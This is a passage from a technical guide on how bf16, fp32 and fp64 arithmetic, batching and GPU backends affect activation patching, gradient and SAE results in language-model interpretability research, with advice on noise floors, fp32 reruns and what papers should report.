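| Repeat a sample of prompts in fp32 | Twice the memory, up to three times the time per prompt | Nearly all 16-bit arithmetic error, including errors that all the bf16 runs share |
| Add small noise to the fp32 run | About 30 forward and backward passes | Gradients too unstable even for fp32 |
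| Repeat the smallest effects in fp64 | Four times the memory of bf16, and much slower arithmetic on many GPUs | The fp32 floor, and bugs that look like rounding |

### Weights, activations and settings

If a claim is about a model released in bf16, the natural reference is the released weights run with fp32 arithmetic. Converting the weights is exact, because every bf16 number is also an fp32 number whose last sixteen fraction bits are zero. The output still changes, because a bf16 run rounds every intermediate value between operations, as *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026) explains. Suppose a weight and an activation both equal 1.0078125, which bf16 stores exactly. Their product is about 1.015686. A bf16 run rounds it to 1.015625, while an fp32 run keeps the remaining digits, so the next layer receives a different number.

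Saving bf16 activations as fp32 does not recover the precision lost to rounding, because a value rounded to 1.015625 in bf16 is still 1.015625 in fp32. Converting to fp32 before subtracting or averaging is still worthwhile, because those steps then add almost no further error.

Some checkpoints, including GPT-2's, come in fp32. A script that loads one in bf16 and then converts it to fp32 will run fp32 arithmetic on rounded weights. This is a nuisance when it happens by accident, but it can also serve as a control that separates the error due to rounded weights from the error due to low-precision arithmetic. Salishev and colleagues used this control on Pythia-70M to show that almost all the damage came from the arithmetic.

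The timing of the conversion can matter too. One of Bakshi's two copies of SmolLM2-135M was converted to bf16 during loading and the other after loading. Their weights were equal, but their logits differed, probably because converting after loading also rounds constants that aren't weights, such as the frequencies that encode token positions.

For Llama-3.1-8B, an fp32 copy of the output matrix takes 2.1 gigabytes, but a logit difference between two tokens needs only one vector, the difference between their output weights. Computing the output projection in fp32 can't remove errors from earlier layers. When Du and colleagues traced TinyLlama layer by layer, the bf16 and fp16 hidden states differed by 0.39% after the first layer and by about 1% just before the output projection.

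The precision of "float32" operations also depends on the settings. PyTorch leaves TF32 on by default for convolutions, which many vision models use to read image patches, so a researcher has to turn it off separately. For bf16 matrix products, setting `torch.backends.cuda.matmul.allow_bf16_reduced_precision_reduction` to `False` stops the GPU from reducing the precision of partial sums. With TF32, AMD's MI300 GPUs round accumulated sums down, which gives the errors a small negative bias that averaging over prompts won't remove.

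### Batch shape and the unpatched control

*Factorized Context Attention* (2026) measured how much batching alone changes a model's scores. On 225 multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B processed sequences of different lengths both one at a time and in batches of eight. The median change in an answer option's score was 0.25, and the largest was 1.75. In bf16 these scores are spaced 0.125 apart, so the median change was two steps. Repeating the same batch on 11 of the questions gave identical scores.

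Repeating the unpatched run in an identical batch would therefore show no noise. Measuring the noise floor requires two unpatched runs that add numbers in different orders, for example at batch sizes of 1 and 8.

Sequence length has a similar effect. In exact arithmetic, a language model that reads from left to right makes the same prediction for a token whether or not more text follows. *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (2026) tested this on Huginn, a model that applies the same layers repeatedly. Log-probabilities differed by up to 0.37 in bf16 but by 0.00006 in fp32.

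The safest approach is to run the unpatched prompt in the same batch as its patched versions, with the same padding, cache setting and attention code. A quick test of this setup is to fill a batch with copies of one prompt and check that all the rows agree.

The floor is then the standard deviation, across all unpatched prompts, of the change in the metric between two batch sizes. Each change is the difference between two rounded outputs, just like a patching score, so the standard deviation estimates the error of one patching score without rescaling. For an interaction, the error is about 1.4 times as large. Both figures are minimums, since the test misses errors that the two batch sizes share.

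The more components a study tests, the further above the floor an effect should be. If the noise were normally distributed, an average of six or seven of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would exceed twice the floor by chance, and 0.4 would exceed three times the floor. Kadu and colleagues required a stricter factor of ten for interactions, which makes sense when the floor may be too low.

### Repeating a sample in fp32

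An fp32 rerun is the most informative check for most studies, and it doesn't have to cover every prompt. Timings from Bergson, a library for collecting a model's gradient on each example, give an idea of how long a rerun takes. The timings, from Bergson's *Numerical Stability*, are for 500 documents on one A100 GPU. "Math attention" is PyTorch's plain implementation of attention, which doesn't use the optimized kernels.

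| Settings | Pythia-160M | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 31 s | 46 s |
| bf16, math attention | 31 s | 54 s |
| fp32 with TF32 products | 27 s | 51 s |
| fp32 | 35 s | 132 s |
| fp32, math attention | 41 s | 141 s |

TF32 isn't a substitute for an fp32 reference, although Bergson suggests that it may be enough for many models. TF32 reads only ten fraction bits of each input, which can change the input by nearly one part in a thousand. Lee found that noise of one part in ten thousand was enough to spoil most of the lower-layer gradients on Gemma-4's image prompts.

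A random sample of prompts will show the typical error but can easily miss rare failures. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) compared a quantity computed from squared gradients in bf16 and fp32. The median ratio of the two was 1.00, but in one set of 512 sequences, the bf16 value was more than ten times too large for three or four sequences, and the worst was off by a factor of 1,582. A random sample of 20 sequences would have about a 15% chance of including at least one of four such cases, and a 95% chance would require a sample of about 270.

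It is better to rerun the prompts with the largest bf16 gradients, since these failures make gradients larger, and to add some random prompts to catch errors that only change the direction. The same study found that repeating the bf16 gradients reproduced the failures bit for bit, so a reproducibility test would have missed them. The errors came from the backward arithmetic in the lower layers. Running the backward pass of layers 0 to 15 in fp32 cut the error at the bottom of the model to 1.7% of its original size, while using fp32 only in the upper layers left 96%. In Lee's Gemma-4 tests, an fp32 backward pass hardly helped because the errors came from the hidden states. Running only the backward pass in fp32 is therefore a good early step, because if that fixes the gradient, the forward pass can stay in bf16.

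For patching, a precision check should compare the scores of individual components on individual prompts. *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* shows a useful design with three versions of each run: all bf16, an fp32 output projection on the same bf16 hidden states, and fp32 throughout with the same rounded weights. If the second version agrees with the third, only the output layer needs more precision. In that study, some exact plateaus in the model's step-by-step predictions were artifacts of bf16 and disappeared at higher precision, but the broader pattern remained.

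If the two formats disagree more than expected, comparing their hidden states layer by layer helps find the cause. Gradual growth in the difference, which Du and colleagues saw in TinyLlama, is normal. A sudden jump at one layer suggests a switch of experts, an overflow or a bug.

When the fp32 model doesn't fit on the GPU, part of it can run on the CPU, which is slow but tolerable for 20 prompts. For the 31-billion-parameter Gemma-4, Lee instead used 4-bit weights and compared bf16 with fp32 arithmetic on the quantized model. This measures the quantized model's arithmetic error, which is only a rough guide to the error in the original.

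### Checking fp32 itself

Adding noise to the fp32 run, as Lee did, tests whether fp32 is precise enough to determine a gradient. Testing five prompts at three noise levels with two random seeds takes 30 passes. A gradient that changes under relative noise of 10⁻⁶ needs fp64. One that is stable at 10⁻⁶ but changes at 10⁻⁴, as many of Gemma-4's did, needs fp32 rather than bf16.

For patching, fp64 is worth using when an effect or interaction is close to the fp32 floor. It is also useful for checking a gradient by finite differences, which means nudging an activation and comparing the change in the output with the change the gradient predicts. *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* did this check in fp64 because the hidden states in GPT-2's later layers are so large that the signal was lost to cancellation in fp32. The largest relative error was 8.4 × 10⁻⁷.

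Running in fp64 can also help distinguish rounding errors from bugs. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* recommends it when two implementations of a model disagree in fp32. A disagreement that shrinks by about eight orders of magnitude came from rounding, while one that stays the same size came from a bug. If it shrinks only a little, the model code may be converting values to fp32 inside normalization or softmax, as some code does regardless of the format the user requested. The run isn't an fp64 reference until the researcher removes those conversions.

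### Formats by type of claim

The evidence is much better for some types of claim than for others, and little of it comes from running the same interpretability experiment in two numerical formats.

| Claim | Format that suffices | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large effect of a single patch | bf16 model, fp32 logits and metric, if the effect is well above the measured floor | Wu and Xu's errors imply about 0.045 per logit in bf16 with fused attention | Moderate: they measured logits, not patches |
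| Ranking of many components | fp32 throughout; bf16 for a first shortlist | Circuit discovery in 8 bits was close to guessing on one task; bf16 ties reversed a ranking of retrieval models | Good against 8 bits, indirect against bf16 |
| Lower-layer gradients on long prompts | fp32 with math attention, plus the noise test | Lee found almost unrelated bf16 and fp32 gradients | Strong for Gemma-4, weak for other families |
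| Interactions | fp32 above ten times the measured floor, fp64 below it | Most control pairs in GPT-2 small were too close to the fp32 floor; Fujisawa's fp32 runs disagreed at a similar scale to the best approximations | Good, but from two models |
| Presence of a known feature | 16-bit activations; 8-bit weights for most features | Yeung's fixed-SAE tests; Duan's survival rates | Good on average, weak for one feature on one token |
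| The same features after retraining | None, unless the activations are byte-identical | Yeung recovered 61% of features with fp16 storage but 23% with a new seed | Strong for short runs on GPT-2 small |

A study that reads or patches attention weights should use fp32 even for large effects. Such a study generally needs the eager version of attention, and Wu and Xu found that in bf16 the eager and fused versions produced different next tokens on 8% of prompts.

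In retraining, 16-bit storage adds less variation than the choice of seed, so a second seed is a better use of computing time than an fp32 cache. Precision matters more for the optimizer's running averages. Goodfire's tests support keeping them in fp32, or at least using stochastic rounding.

### What the tools advise

TransformerLens gives the most specific advice. Its debugging page recommends fp32 with eager attention on both sides of a comparison, and starts with a single token before moving to longer inputs. For the largest difference between its own output and that of the Hugging Face library, it gives these typical limits:

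| Setting | Normal difference |
|---|---|
| fp32, eager attention | below 0.00005; 0.0001 or more is suspicious |
| fp32, PyTorch's fused attention | below 0.0005 |
| bf16, eager attention | below 0.01 |

The limit for bf16 would be badly misleading as an error bar. Neighbouring bf16 numbers near 20 are 0.125 apart, so two logits of that size that differ by less than 0.01 must be equal. The two programs stay within the limit because they make the same rounding errors. Eager and fused attention round differently, and when Wu and Xu compared them in bf16, the largest logit difference averaged 2.08.

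TransformerLens also advises users to compare the models first without its optional weight changes, then to turn the changes on one by one. One of these changes can lose precision in bf16 because it multiplies the normalization scales into the next layer's weights, and the product of two bf16 numbers usually has more digits than bf16 can hold. The weight changes should therefore be computed in fp32. For mixture-of-experts models, TransformerLens recommends leaving the weights unchanged.

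Bergson includes a diagnostic that runs examples separately and in batches, with and without padding. It tries progressively more conservative settings and reports the one that takes the least compute among those that give consistent gradients. Other libraries could usefully copy it, but it tests consistency rather than accuracy, so gradients that are wrong in the same way in every batch would pass.

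For second derivatives, *Numerical stability*, a guide to a library that computes a model's curvature, recommends fp64 for validation and fp32 for most models up to about a billion parameters. It accepts bf16 for models of 7 billion or more, with noise of about 1% in each product of the curvature matrix and a vector. It advises against fp16 because small values underflow. The 1% figure is a rule of thumb, and in Gemma-4's lower layers even first derivatives were inaccurate in bf16. Where the figure holds, the error would matter little in a correction that is 5% of an effect.

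### User reports and broken backends

Many users have noticed that their results depend on the numerical format. In a Hugging Face forum thread nnethercott started about logits changing with batching, another user found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave different logits for a prompt when it was run alone and when it was run in a batch of copies. The differences disappeared in fp32, though part of the model then had to run on the CPU. In *Model.generate use_cache=True generates different results than use_cache=False*, a user traced the difference to loading the model in bf16. In *Difference in Log Probabilities Between vLLM and HF Model in Identical Environment*, the two log-probabilities became nearly equal once both vLLM and the Hugging Face model used fp32.

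These reports fit the controlled measurements well, but they are less useful for judging how large the numerical differences are, because users often apply very strict tests. The original example in nnethercott's thread used a PyTorch function that, by default, tolerates a relative difference of only about one part in 100,000, which ordinary fp32 rounding can exceed.

A broken backend can look like a precision problem but needs a different remedy. The clearest case involves the indirect object task itself. pbalogh, in *MPS (Apple Silicon) backend produces silently incorrect model outputs*, ran GPT-2 small in TransformerLens on an Apple M4 computer, on the CPU and then on the graphics processor through MPS, Apple's GPU backend for PyTorch. The prompt was a version of the "Mary" and "John" sentence:

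| | CPU | MPS |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Mary" | 67.7% | 0.00% |
| Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" | +3.36 | −0.99 |
| Top prediction | "Mary" | "the" |

There was no error message, and pbalogh had run about 100 patching experiments before noticing the problem. The logit difference changed by 4.36, whereas rounding might change it by 0.0001 in fp32, the TransformerLens default that the script used. pbalogh blames PyTorch's MPS code, which had many open reports of silently wrong results, but didn't identify the faulty operation. pbalogh's report covers only PyTorch 2.8.0 with TransformerLens 2.17.0, so other versions may behave differently.

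An fp32 rerun on the same device wouldn't have caught this fault, because the model was already in fp32. Running one familiar prompt on the CPU catches it in seconds, as does checking that GPT-2 still gives "Mary" the higher probability.

Users sometimes blame the backend for a format error. In *MPS bf16 softmax produces NaN on M5 Max (regression from M4)*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a user reported that attention returned "not a number" on a new chip. Someone who tested the operation got correct results on rows of up to 33 million entries, but found two ways to produce the symptom. The first is to mask every score in a row with minus infinity. The second is to mask every score with −1,000,000,000 in fp16. That number is within the range of bf16 and fp32, but fp16 converts it to minus infinity, so the row fails in the same way. Switching to fp32 would fix this second case, which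 could make a format error look like a hardware fault.

Lee mentions an unresolved case of this kind, a GitHub report of sudden gradient spikes while fine-tuning the 31-billion-parameter Gemma-4 model on text. The reporter traced the spikes to attention in three middle layers, whereas Lee's image prompts pointed to feedforward networks. The maintainers haven't confirmed an explanation, so the cause could be rounding, the model's own instability or a bug.

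### What a paper should report

"We ran the model in bf16" leaves out most of what a reader needs. The stored weights, the arithmetic, the logits and the saved activations can all have different formats. The attention code, TF32 setting, batch size, padding and device also affect the rounding. A short statement can cover all of this, here with invented figures:

> We ran Llama-3.1-8B with its released bf16 weights and bf16 arithmetic, and computed the logits and metric in fp32. We used PyTorch 2.11 on one A100, with fused attention, TF32 off, no cache, and batches of 16 padded to 64 tokens. Changing the batch size shifted the unpatched logit difference by 0.05 (standard deviation over 500 prompts). When we repeated 40 prompts in fp32, we found a typical error of 0.06 in the single-head scores, and 17 of the top 20 heads stayed the same.

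The last two sentences let a reader judge whether numerical error could explain any effect in the paper. On one prompt, it could explain a head's score of 0.04 but not a score of 0.5. For an average over prompts, the paper should also give the error of the average, preferably estimated from the fp32 comparison, because that comparison includes biases that don't shrink with more prompts.

Researchers should report agreement for individual items. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, changes in accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine. The paper recommends reporting example-by-example agreement and the configuration in which the model ran. For patching, the equivalent measures are the error in each component's score and the overlap between the top components at the two precisions. The total effect or the circuit's size could stay similar even if every component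 in the circuit changed.

Studies of gradients should also report the result of the noise test or a comparison with fp32 at the layers they discuss, since a good match in the upper layers is weak evidence of a good match in the lower ones. Studies of SAE features should report the formats of the activations used for training and of the optimizer state, along with the number of seeds in which each important feature reappeared.

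Researchers who use a commercial service often can't learn these details, but they can find the precision of the logits. With the method of Zhang and colleagues, 20 log-probabilities from a single request are enough to distinguish fp32, bf16, fp16 and FP8. If researchers publish the log-probabilities without rounding them for display, readers can repeat the test.
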